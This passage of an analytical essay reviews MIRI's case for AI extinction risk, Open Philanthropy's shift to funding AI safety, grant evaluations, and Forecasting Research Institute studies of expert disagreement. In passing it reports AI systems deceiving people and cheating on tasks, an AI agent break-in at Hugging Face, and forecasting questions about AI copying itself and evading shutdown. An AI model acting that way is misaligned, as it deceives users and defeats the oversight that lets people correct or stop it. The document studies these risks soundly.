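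Critics find this pattern suspicious. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine Asterisk, wrote that today's systems have almost nothing in common with those Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, yet he and Soares had reached exactly the same conclusions about them as he had then. Collier thought the new technology might count against their argument, since companies train AI on human writing, which contains human values.

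A MIRI staff member replied that the argument had never depended on how people would build AI. It would be very hard to give the right goals to any system able to do the great things people want from AI, and neural networks made the problem worse because nobody understands how they work. Another reader answered that "very hard to make safe" is a weaker claim than "everyone dies", because an AI might get out of control and still leave survivors, or have no goals of its own. To rule out those cases, MIRI needs to show something about how real systems work. A critic of *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, similarly objected that the argument relied on AI improving very suddenly. If people first had three years to work with nearly human-level systems, it would be much harder to say whether AI would take over.

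Readers of the communications strategy complained that MIRI had made hardly any predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky's usual answer is that an ending can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. Few people can guess the next move of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but anyone can predict that it will win. One reader replied that scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast that of 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it next month. Another weakness of the chess example is that people trust Stockfish to win because it has already won so many games, while no AI has taken over the world.

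MIRI's staff claim some successes, pointing out that AI systems now deceive people and cheat on their tasks, as MIRI had warned for years. But in 2013 Steinhardt and Amodei also expected weak systems to misbehave visibly, unlike Yudkowsky's smile-loving machine, so this misbehaviour fits their view at least as well as MIRI's. The evidence for MIRI would be clearer if companies corrected such faults in one generation of AI and the corrections failed in a much more powerful one.

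### What the field lost

Other critics accept that the danger is real but regret that MIRI stopped concentrating on research. One reader commented under a MIRI newsletter (2024) that a pause is worth having because researchers can use the extra time, and asked why MIRI should not therefore pay people to work on the problems that must be solved. The same reader asked how MIRI's remaining theorists would earn a living, and joked that an institute calling for a ban on research into machine intelligence needed another new name.

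One staff member disagreed when Bourgon announced the strategy. They thought MIRI was still best at research, and that solid technical arguments aimed at AI companies and governments' scientific advisers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

MIRI still funds a small amount of alignment research. It is hard to say how much the field lost when the rest ended. Dewey had estimated that the mathematical theory, once mature, would have about a 10% chance of helping significantly, and by that estimate the loss was serious. But Soares had hoped to complete the central theory by 2020, and that year MIRI's researchers were still publishing new frameworks for it. MIRI's staff also believed that no alignment research anywhere was likely to succeed in time. If they were right, they gave up less than the critics suppose.

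Yudkowsky and Soares have a more radical reason for not devoting the halt to alignment research. They think people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment. They would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, or to copy human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those successors. A donor who finds this far-fetched should value the halt less than Yudkowsky and Soares do, unless ordinary researchers could make good use of it. Readers of *New report*, which announced the model agreement, disagreed about how the halt would end. One thought the agreement lacked an exit plan, and another replied that it would set up an international body with the power to change the rules.

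### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His warning spread far more widely than earlier ones. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been saying much the same for years. By then more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter on pacing the technology, and several chief executives had called for a possible slowdown. MIRI wrote on its website that it had been warning of extinction for more than two decades and that the policy world had only recently noticed.

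MIRI probably deserves some of the credit, since it described the problem early and drew other people into the field. But the public alarm of 2026 had many causes. In autumn 2025 another American nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a letter on superintelligence. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates among the signatories, as well as religious leaders and politicians from the left and right. A documentary, *The AI Doc*, sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days, and MIRI's only part in it was interviews with two of its staff. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. An insider's resignation may also have persuaded people who were unconvinced by two decades of warnings from outsiders.

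The demands that followed were also milder than MIRI's. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the employees for asking for "pacing" rather than a pause or shutdown, and for not stating the full extent of the danger, because this allowed more people to sign. MIRI had rejected this kind of tactful compromise on the ground that a diluted message could not produce strong enough laws. If the employees' approach leads to a real agreement, that will be evidence against MIRI's view of politics, even though MIRI would welcome the agreement. If governments instead accept a modest slowdown and then lose interest, MIRI will have been right about compromise but will be no closer to a halt.

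## From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving: choosing priorities without measurement

GiveWell declined to recommend MIRI in 2012. Four years later, Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, gave MIRI a grant. Holden Karnofsky co-founded both organisations, and between the two decisions he changed his mind about what a funder should accept as evidence.

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to look for charities that were "proven, cost-effective, scalable", a standard Karnofsky recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). A typical recommendation was a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Randomised trials had already shown that the nets save lives, so GiveWell's staff only had to check whether the charity delivered them and how much it spent.

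Such trials rarely exist for scientific research or political campaigns. In 2011 the founders announced a separate project, GiveWell Labs, for causes that could not meet the standard. Its main donors were Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a centre for the study of philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz worked with GiveWell instead of hiring their own staff so that other donors could use the research too. The project became Open Philanthropy, and in November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

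### Choosing a cause

Many funders pick a cause they care about and analyse their options only when comparing charities within it. Open Philanthropy held that the choice of cause may matter more than any later decision, and set three criteria for it. A cause should be important (it affects many people deeply), neglected (other funders have left useful work undone) and tractable (more money would lead to progress).

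An invented example shows how the criteria combine. One disease kills a million people a year and receives $10 billion a year in funding. Another kills 100,000 and receives $10 million. Suppose that doubling the spending on either would cut its deaths by a tenth. Another $10 billion for the first disease would save 100,000 people at $100,000 each, while another $10 million for the second would save 10,000 people at $1,000 each. The smaller problem is the better cause because it receives so little funding that each extra dollar saves a hundred times as many lives.

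For catastrophic risks, only neglectedness is easy to check, since anyone can add up the grants. Importance depends on the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and tractability depends on whether anybody can prevent it. Low spending makes the next dollar more valuable if the danger is real, but it may also mean that informed people have looked and found nothing to worry about.

In June 2014 Karnofsky wrote that his staff were trying to find out whether the lack of work on AI risk came from justified confidence or from inaction. Two years later, in an essay for Open Philanthropy, he warned that a funder with only a superficial understanding of unpopular projects will tend to choose those that others rejected for good reasons. He proposed relying on people who know a field thoroughly, but this works only if the funder can identify them.

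### Nine failures in ten

The same essay set out hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy tries to maximise expected value, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. It would therefore be indifferent between a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of preventing none.

Suppose a funder spends $10 million on ten risky grants. If nine achieve nothing and the tenth prevents 5,000 deaths, the cost is $2,000 per death prevented, the same as for ten safe grants. If the tenth prevents 50,000 deaths, the cost falls to $200. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the largest success, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how well the funder chose.

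Luck also affects a funder's results. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, all ten will fail about 35% of the time. If the funder is too optimistic and the true chance is 2%, all ten will fail about 82% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after ten failures, still think there is a 30% chance that the funder was right. Fifty failures in a row would be much stronger evidence against the funder, since the probability of that is 0.5% if the true chance is 10% and 36% if it is 2%.

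Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, in which a few huge successes pay for many losses. But investors can tell from their financial returns which companies succeeded. A foundation gets no such return when a grant prevents a pandemic, so it may never learn that the grant succeeded.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* supports the approach by citing the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution; Katharine McCormick's funding of the work behind the contraceptive pill; and the March of Dimes, a charity that funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. These are good examples of funders who succeeded without strong evidence at the outset. But once the work began, plant breeders could learn from every harvest and medical researchers could test the pill and the vaccine on people, while nobody working to prevent nuclear war has comparable feedback.

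Estimates of expected value also tend to be too high for the grants a funder chooses. Suppose 100 proposals are equally good, and the funder's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 30%. If it funds the 16 with the highest estimates, those estimates will be about 45% too high on average, because it has selected for overestimates. Coefficient Giving accepts that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants.

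The 2016 essay argues that a hits-based funder should not insist on strong evidence or defer to expert opinion, although Karnofsky thought it would be a bad sign if no experts at all agreed with a grant. The funder should also accept some conflicts of interest, since the people who understand a neglected subject best are often friends. He expected outsiders to see such a funder as overconfident and underinformed, and conceded that they might sometimes be right. But a funder that expects criticism even when it decides well will learn little from criticism of its mistakes. Soares's similar forecast about MIRI's papers has the same drawback.

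### Dividing the money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy practises worldview diversification, which means giving substantial sums to the best causes according to each worldview it finds highly plausible, rather than putting all its money into the cause with the highest estimated value. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that makes some causes look far better than others, such as beliefs about whether animals or future generations count as much as people alive today.

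Suppose a funder thinks two worldviews are equally likely. Under one, a dollar spent on preventing extinction does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on mosquito nets, and under the other it does no good. The expected value of the extinction dollar is then 500 times higher, so a funder that maximised expected value would spend everything on preventing extinction, despite believing there was a 50% chance of achieving nothing. This method tends to favour whichever worldview has the largest numbers, even when the evidence for them is weak.

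Open Philanthropy says it divides its money among causes because it can make a large difference in several of them, while the returns in any single one would diminish quickly. In its early years, most of the money went to charities with measured results. Peter Hurford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, counted $154 million in grants from that period, of which $96 million had gone to GiveWell's top charities.

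The policy limits the damage from a mistaken worldview, but it also means spending a good deal of money on causes that the correct one would rank low. It does not determine how much money each worldview gets. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes an effort to make the last dollar do equal good within each area and "sometimes across" areas, and admits that in some budget decisions between worldviews, one side's gain is still another's loss. Nobody can measure the results of an AI grant and a grant for bed nets on the same scale, so the staff have to settle those decisions by judgement.

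### Why Karnofsky took AI risk seriously

When Karnofsky first heard MIRI's case in 2007, he accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that it would not necessarily share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the rest of the argument, and hardly anybody with relevant credentials endorsed it. He assumed that every important question has experts, and that in this case they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. By 2012 he thought he had found the counterargument in the distinction between tools and agents, and he based part of his critique of MIRI on it.

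He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

Karnofsky was still far from MIRI's position in a conversation recorded in January 2014 (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He saw little point in separating risks of extinction from other global catastrophes, because any disaster of unprecedented size might end the growth in living standards that began with the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky replied that a disaster with a 90% chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects was 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the probabilities were mostly guesswork. His staff were briefly studying every global catastrophic risk they could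 identify. He came away more convinced that MIRI's staff did not rest their case on tiny probabilities.

Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, before it was published. He thought it made much the same argument as MIRI and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. A conference in early 2015 reinforced his impression that there were no strong counterarguments.

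He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the danger involved both technical and social questions and did not belong to any branch of computer science. The experts had been silent, he decided, only because they had not thought about it. His reading on machine learning added to his concern, since the methods then making rapid progress seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

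Karnofsky then wondered whether AI risk was still neglected, since the attention that had persuaded him might also have persuaded other funders, and Elon Musk had just promised money for research. Open Philanthropy commissioned Daniel Dewey to survey the field in 2015, and the following year Karnofsky called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

### What would have shown the new view wrong?

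Karnofsky had good reason to change his mind about experts, because his old belief had led him to expect a good rebuttal and none appeared. Suppose it was equally likely that researchers had a counterargument in mind and that they had never considered the subject. If the chance of no good rebuttal appearing was 20% in the first case and 80% in the second, the lack of one should lower the probability of hidden counterarguments from 50% to 20%. In the nanotechnology debate, by contrast, Smalley quickly produced specific chemical objections to Drexler's machines once provoked.

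The test had flaws. Karnofsky described his prediction in 2016, after he knew the result, and he judged the quality of the criticisms himself. Much of his information about researchers' opinions came from friends. Learning that experts have not considered a danger also removes a reason to dismiss it but gives no reason to believe in it.

The new view is harder to test than the old one. If no field has the relevant expertise, a computer scientist who dismisses the danger can always be discounted as the wrong kind of expert. Karnofsky wrote that nobody had clearly put more thought into the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. But people who find an argument unconvincing rarely spend ten years on it, so those who have studied it longest will mostly be believers, whether or not the argument is sound.

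He allowed that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones, but did not name a result that would change his mind back. He could have named a technical objection that persuaded people already worried about AI, or a group of sceptics who studied the arguments at length and remained sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute later paid people to take part in an experiment of the second kind. He could also have named evidence from the behaviour of AI systems. Events such as the Hugging Face break-in have favoured his view, but they support the claim that AI systems can escape control, which is weaker than the claim that they might end civilisation.

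### Reasoning without feedback

Karnofsky's other change of mind matters to every organisation in this field. In 2007 he believed that individual reasoning is so unreliable that good ideas come almost entirely from feedback loops, or from competition that weeds out bad ones. He therefore doubted that most charities achieved much, and was more doubtful about MIRI than about most others. By 2016 he thought that people could sometimes do great good through logic and careful study alone. The table lists the main evidence that changed his mind.

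| Evidence | What impressed Karnofsky | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred claimed successes of American foundations | Many succeeded with less feedback than he expected | The list leaves out the failures |
| Research centres such as Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the Pentagon's DARPA | They produced great value with little competition | Their engineers could test each device |
| Jeremy Bentham and other Enlightenment thinkers | Simple logic led them to views that now look far-sighted | Thinkers whose ideas lost are less famous |
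| Great scientists who wrote on other subjects | They made fewer bad errors than he expected | He looked up only famous ones |
| Visits to charities | He found fewer problems than he expected | A well-run charity may still achieve little |

He had considered the objection that only successes survive in the record. He thought the impressive foundations were too few and too prominent to be the lucky winners among thousands, and that some scientists had been right on several unrelated subjects. This answers part of the objection, but a stronger test would take everyone who held a particular position in a given year, such as the members of a scientific academy in 1800, and have judges score their predictions without knowing who made them.

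The change was also smaller than it sounds. Karnofsky still thought that feedback loops were powerful, that most people in effective altruism (a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers) underrated them, and that a donor with little time could reasonably stick to GiveWell's charities. By 2016 he had also come to trust the movement's judgement more, partly because Open Philanthropy's three criteria had led it to causes the movement already favoured, among them farm animals, pandemics and AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the people who applied the criteria belonged to the movement.

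### Counting the hits

If a few hits justify all the failures, a funder ought to be able to find them. Hurford proposed to look for them outside Open Philanthropy. One version of the study would have divided the total successes of the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000 by their total spending. In a later version, judges would have compared grants from risk-taking funders with grants from funders that demanded proof, without knowing which funder had made which grant. Hurford offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, for someone to do the work. The project ended in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital record of their grants, and existing records usually began after 2000.

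Open Philanthropy's historical research could not make up for the lack of measurement. Its list of a hundred successes came from a casebook by Joel Fleishman, who had no reason to count failures in such a book.

Coefficient Giving describes three hits among its own grants in detail. From 2017 it supported David Baker, who used AI to design proteins and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It was the first major funder of the American campaign to allow more housing. Its grants to animal charities helped to win promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. The disappointments include genetic technology against malaria, which has not yet saved lives, and a campaign after Covid-19 for pandemic preparedness funding, most of which legislators never authorised.

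None of the three hits involved reducing catastrophic risk, but one of the disappointments was an attempt to do so. That may reflect how visible the results are more than how good the grants were. Anyone can check whether a law passed or a company kept its promise. In housing, the effects of one early grant can even be traced. Berger recalls in Stanford Social Innovation Review that it allowed Brian Hanlon, a Forest Service employee who campaigned in his spare time, to work on housing full-time and later to found an influential group, California YIMBY.

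The staff who recommend grants also predict what will happen and check the predictions later, and Open Philanthropy has published statistics on their accuracy. Forecasters can improve because they learn whether their predictions were right, for example whether a grantee hired five researchers by June. But such forecasts can cover only the early steps of a theory of change, so accuracy on them is not evidence that the staff are equally good at judging which research would prevent a disaster.

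### Twenty-three small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, run by EA Funds, pooled donations and made mostly small grants to people working on AI risk and similar problems. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) graded every grant from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, including the failures, after each grantee had had about two years to produce something.

| Result | Grants | Money |
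|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. In the table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they account for 41% of the money. Excluding the six grants without information raises the 48% to 65%. The table omits five more grants, worth $195,000, because Sempere saw a conflict of interest in grading them.

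Sempere used a quick method, searching the web and two online forums for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone. At first he treated a lack of online results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these cases, he found work that the grantees had not published or had put somewhere obscure. He kept the individual grades private, partly to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed.

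Sempere published two examples. One grant paid $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, at a cost to the fund of roughly 7 cents a view. Sempere rated this better than expected, but said the videos' value depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he could not determine. A second grant of $50,000 kept a community centre in Moscow open until it could support itself. He rated it as successful as expected, based largely on the organiser's account.

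These grades measure whether people did what the fund paid them to do. Sempere at first found the result disappointing, then reflected that such a success rate might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Any rate would fit that explanation, since the case for hits-based giving depends on the size of the best result, and no one can estimate the size of either example. His more useful finding, which a fund can act on in its next round, was that people with experience of the work they proposed did much better than others.

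### Evaluating the evaluators

Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give away a tenth of their income, instead assessed the funds' procedures to decide which to recommend to its members. According to the charity's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing between them. But the fund recorded too little of its reasoning and replied to applicants slowly, mainly because applications had grown faster than its staff.

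Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, evaluates a fund managed by Longview Philanthropy and is unusually frank about the evaluation's limits. Giving What We Can had started the fund and written its publicity, a role it gave up partway through the evaluation. Two researchers spent about a week on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence. They saw only some of the documents, and only one example of a project that Longview had considered thoroughly and rejected. Townsend adds that experts often disagree about whether a grant in this field does good or harm.

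Townsend was impressed by the range of experts Longview consulted and by the fact that it wrote a theory of change for each grant. Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer one fund to the other, so it recommended both and split its own money equally between them. This was sensible given how little evidence it had. The evaluation is some evidence that both funds choose carefully, but they could still share a mistaken view of the danger.

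Evaluators also have trouble getting feedback. Eevee (2023), in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, complained that funds concerned with the distant future ask donors to "just trust us". Someone who had reviewed such charities for many years replied that the reviews had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and that it was never clear how many people they helped.

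In August 2026 EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund under different managers. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* warns that the favourable 2023 verdict does not apply to the new fund, and that a new evaluation will probably have to wait until early 2027. Sempere's grades are also of little use for judging the new managers. Closing a fund may be the right decision, but outsiders lose much of the small track record they had assembled.

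Founders Pledge, a nonprofit through which entrepreneurs promise part of their wealth to charity, lists ten grants from its own fund, worth about $1.68 million, in its *2025 Impact Report*. More than half of the money went to unofficial talks between experts from different countries, the method Pugwash used. The largest grant, $400,000, paid for research on how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun. The fund also joined other donors in a new consortium that chose 12 nuclear projects, worth $5.44 million, from almost 500 applications. This only partly replaces the roughly $15 million a year that MacArthur had given.

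The section titled "Your impact in 2025" gives only the number of grants, the sum spent and what further donations would allow. The report states each grant's purpose but does not estimate how much risk it removed. Grants made that year could not reasonably be expected to have produced results, but the fund had spent about $1.9 million earlier, and a page on the results of that spending would have been more informative. The lack of this information does not seem to have deterred donors, since the fund received $8.25 million in 2025, almost five times what it gave away.

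### Who vouches for the funders?

Benjamin Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017) is the most thorough critique of such reporting. Hoffman argues that GiveWell measured its impact by the money it moved and the visitors to its website, which measure how much people trusted it, and then used that trust to justify Open Philanthropy, whose results were harder to check. He compares this to a confidence game, in which people keep extending trust that has not yet been shown to be deserved.

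Hoffman thought that even GiveWell's figures for lives saved were untested predictions. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach, which helped deliver vaccines in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000. VillageReach was GiveWell's top charity for most of 2009 to 2011 and received over $2 million as a result. GiveWell later found problems with the charity's expansion and reasons to doubt its own original analysis, but it never published a full review of what the donations achieved and kept counting them in its total.

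Hoffman mainly criticised a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI in 2017, its largest until then outside GiveWell's top charities. Other funders had already promised OpenAI $1 billion. Open Philanthropy wanted the grant to give it influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. Hoffman wrote that a funder needs a record of good results to claim that it knows better than the people it funds. He also found it worrying, though not decisive, that Karnofsky's housemate and future brother-in-law was a leading researcher at OpenAI.

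A reader replied that a funder that moves to causes with higher expected value can reasonably think it has become more effective. Hoffman agreed that its estimate should rise somewhat, but said the funder might instead have become more credulous and should not treat its own claims as evidence that they are true. Another objection was that Good Ventures was not an innocent outsider, since it shared an office with Open Philanthropy and had created it jointly with GiveWell. That weakens the comparison with a confidence game, because the main donor knew what it was paying for, but the record is still missing.

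GiveWell stopped commissioning formal external reviews in 2013 because they were expensive and it thought it was already receiving enough criticism, though it intended to resume them eventually. A decade later Giving What We Can, a sympathetic outside organisation from the same movement, checked GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates. It found only minor errors, but also that the estimates involved more subjective judgement than many donors might expect.

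In 2016 Open Philanthropy promised to tell the people who decide on grants about relevant connections, to look for the best counterarguments and to consult staff without personal ties. These are reasonable safeguards, but in August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funds, so outsiders now have to take its word that the safeguards work. Coefficient Giving's current list of hits and disappointments omits the OpenAI grant, which is the kind of case Hoffman wanted funders to audit.

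### A billion dollars a year

According to Berger's letter, published in March 2026, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, an increase of over 50%. More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Its funding for technical research on AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. It planned to hire about 70 people in 2026.

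Berger admits that for years he struggled to describe the organisation's track record clearly. His summary now includes more than 100,000 lives saved by proven health programmes and better conditions for over 3 billion farm animals. On catastrophic risk, he claims that the organisation "jumpstarted the field" of AI safety, starting in 2015.

The best evidence for that claim is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, with $250,000, when it was some students' side project. The first group had five fellows. MATS now trains several groups a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety or security. Berger discloses that his wife works there.

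Those figures show that the programme trains people who go into the field, but not how many would have gone anyway. MATS admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, and the people it admits would have had other routes into the field. MATS could find out by following the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of them also work on AI safety, the programme has added about 20 people to the field for every 100 it trained. This comparison would give a much better estimate of impact than any this funder has published for AI, and it would cost little more than a survey.

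Berger initially doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now says that people who expected rapid progress forecast it more accurately than he did. In 2026 he told Semafor (*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that the early bets on AI looked "quite prescient". Coefficient Giving helped to start Redwood Research and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Redwood was one of the two main groups that OpenAI asked to analyse the Hugging Face break-in.

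Berger is right that the funder chose its subject well, years before most of its peers. Its grantees helped after the break-in, which shows that companies found them useful. But in 2017 the funder also gave OpenAI $30 million and the backing of a respectable partner, and nobody has worked out whether that made the company more careful or only helped it grow. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of change for making AI go well, and that for now it is spreading its money over work that seems useful in many possible futures.

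## The Forecasting Research Institute: trying to settle expert disagreement by design

Coefficient Giving spends heavily on AI safety because it thinks advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Many well-informed people think that very unlikely, and in 2023 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, paid the Forecasting Research Institute to study why. The institute is an American nonprofit whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for discovering that a few people predict world events much more accurately than others. These superforecasters had built their records on questions resolved within about two years, such as whether a government would fall. The institute wanted to know how they would judge dangers that may take decades to appear, and whether they and specialists in those dangers could persuade one another.

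### Five months of argument

The institute had already tried once, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they worked through 59 questions. Everyone first forecast alone. Superforecasters then joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. Later, the organisers merged the two kinds of team so that the groups could debate and forecast again. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

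The overall figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
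| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates was only slightly larger for AI than for nuclear war. The experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who worried more than average about AI also worried more about pathogens and nuclear weapons, so much of the disagreement may have been about how fragile humanity is in general.

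Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some blamed the format. One, commenting under the institute's announcement, remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for replies. By then, the reasoning was no longer fresh in their mind. Another had wanted to set up calls because complicated assumptions seemed hard to explore in a comment thread. Scott Alexander suspected in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them.

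The experts were also an unusual group. About half of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9%. Their median forecast may not represent the views of their professions, because it comes from people who were willing to spend months debating existential risk.

The forecasts may depend on how the organisers asked for them. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less easily swayed than the public. But a change of wording that moved the experts' answers even tenfold would matter more than the gap between the groups. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's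 research director accepts that nobody knows how to elicit such small probabilities properly. *The Returns to Science* nevertheless treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, while warning that they may be wrong.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The second attempt gave fewer people more time to discuss a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on eight weeks of debate in spring 2023 between eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists, all from the tournament. The worried group were safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and Open Philanthropy's staff recommended the first of them.

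The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public, who had begun to take AI seriously after the release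 of GPT-4 that March.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. One reader did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first argument, that survival would need many things to go right. The sceptics' first argument was that extinction would need many things to go wrong. Each side thought the other was predicting an unlikely outcome that depended on a long series of events.

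Open Philanthropy can't have designed the study to flatter itself, since sceptics who spent 80 hours on its case barely changed their views. Karnofsky had concluded that experts were silent about AI risk because they had not considered it, but these sceptics considered it and still disagreed. However, the organisers had picked them for their scepticism and few of them were AI specialists, so this is only modest evidence about what AI researchers would think after the same amount of work.

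### What a crux is worth

The participants also had to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. The organisers wanted cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. Together, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was.

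Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If this happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it does not happen, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

The score for a crux is the amount of uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability p is

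H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is now 0.217. It would be 0.258 after a yes and 0.189 after a no, a weighted average of 0.213. The question is therefore worth about 0.0045, or 2% of what Alice would learn from an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen. The worried group's best questions scored about the same.

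Sceptics can expect much smaller changes in their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would contradict themselves by giving more than a 10% chance to finding evidence that would raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. A second score measures how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people who disagree. The table shows the median answers for five of the questions.

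| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of a yes (worried / sceptics) | Worried group's estimate after a yes / a no | Sceptics' estimate after a yes / a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, obtain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five leading safety researchers say their estimate of the danger has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
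| The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree that somebody has solved alignment in theory | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

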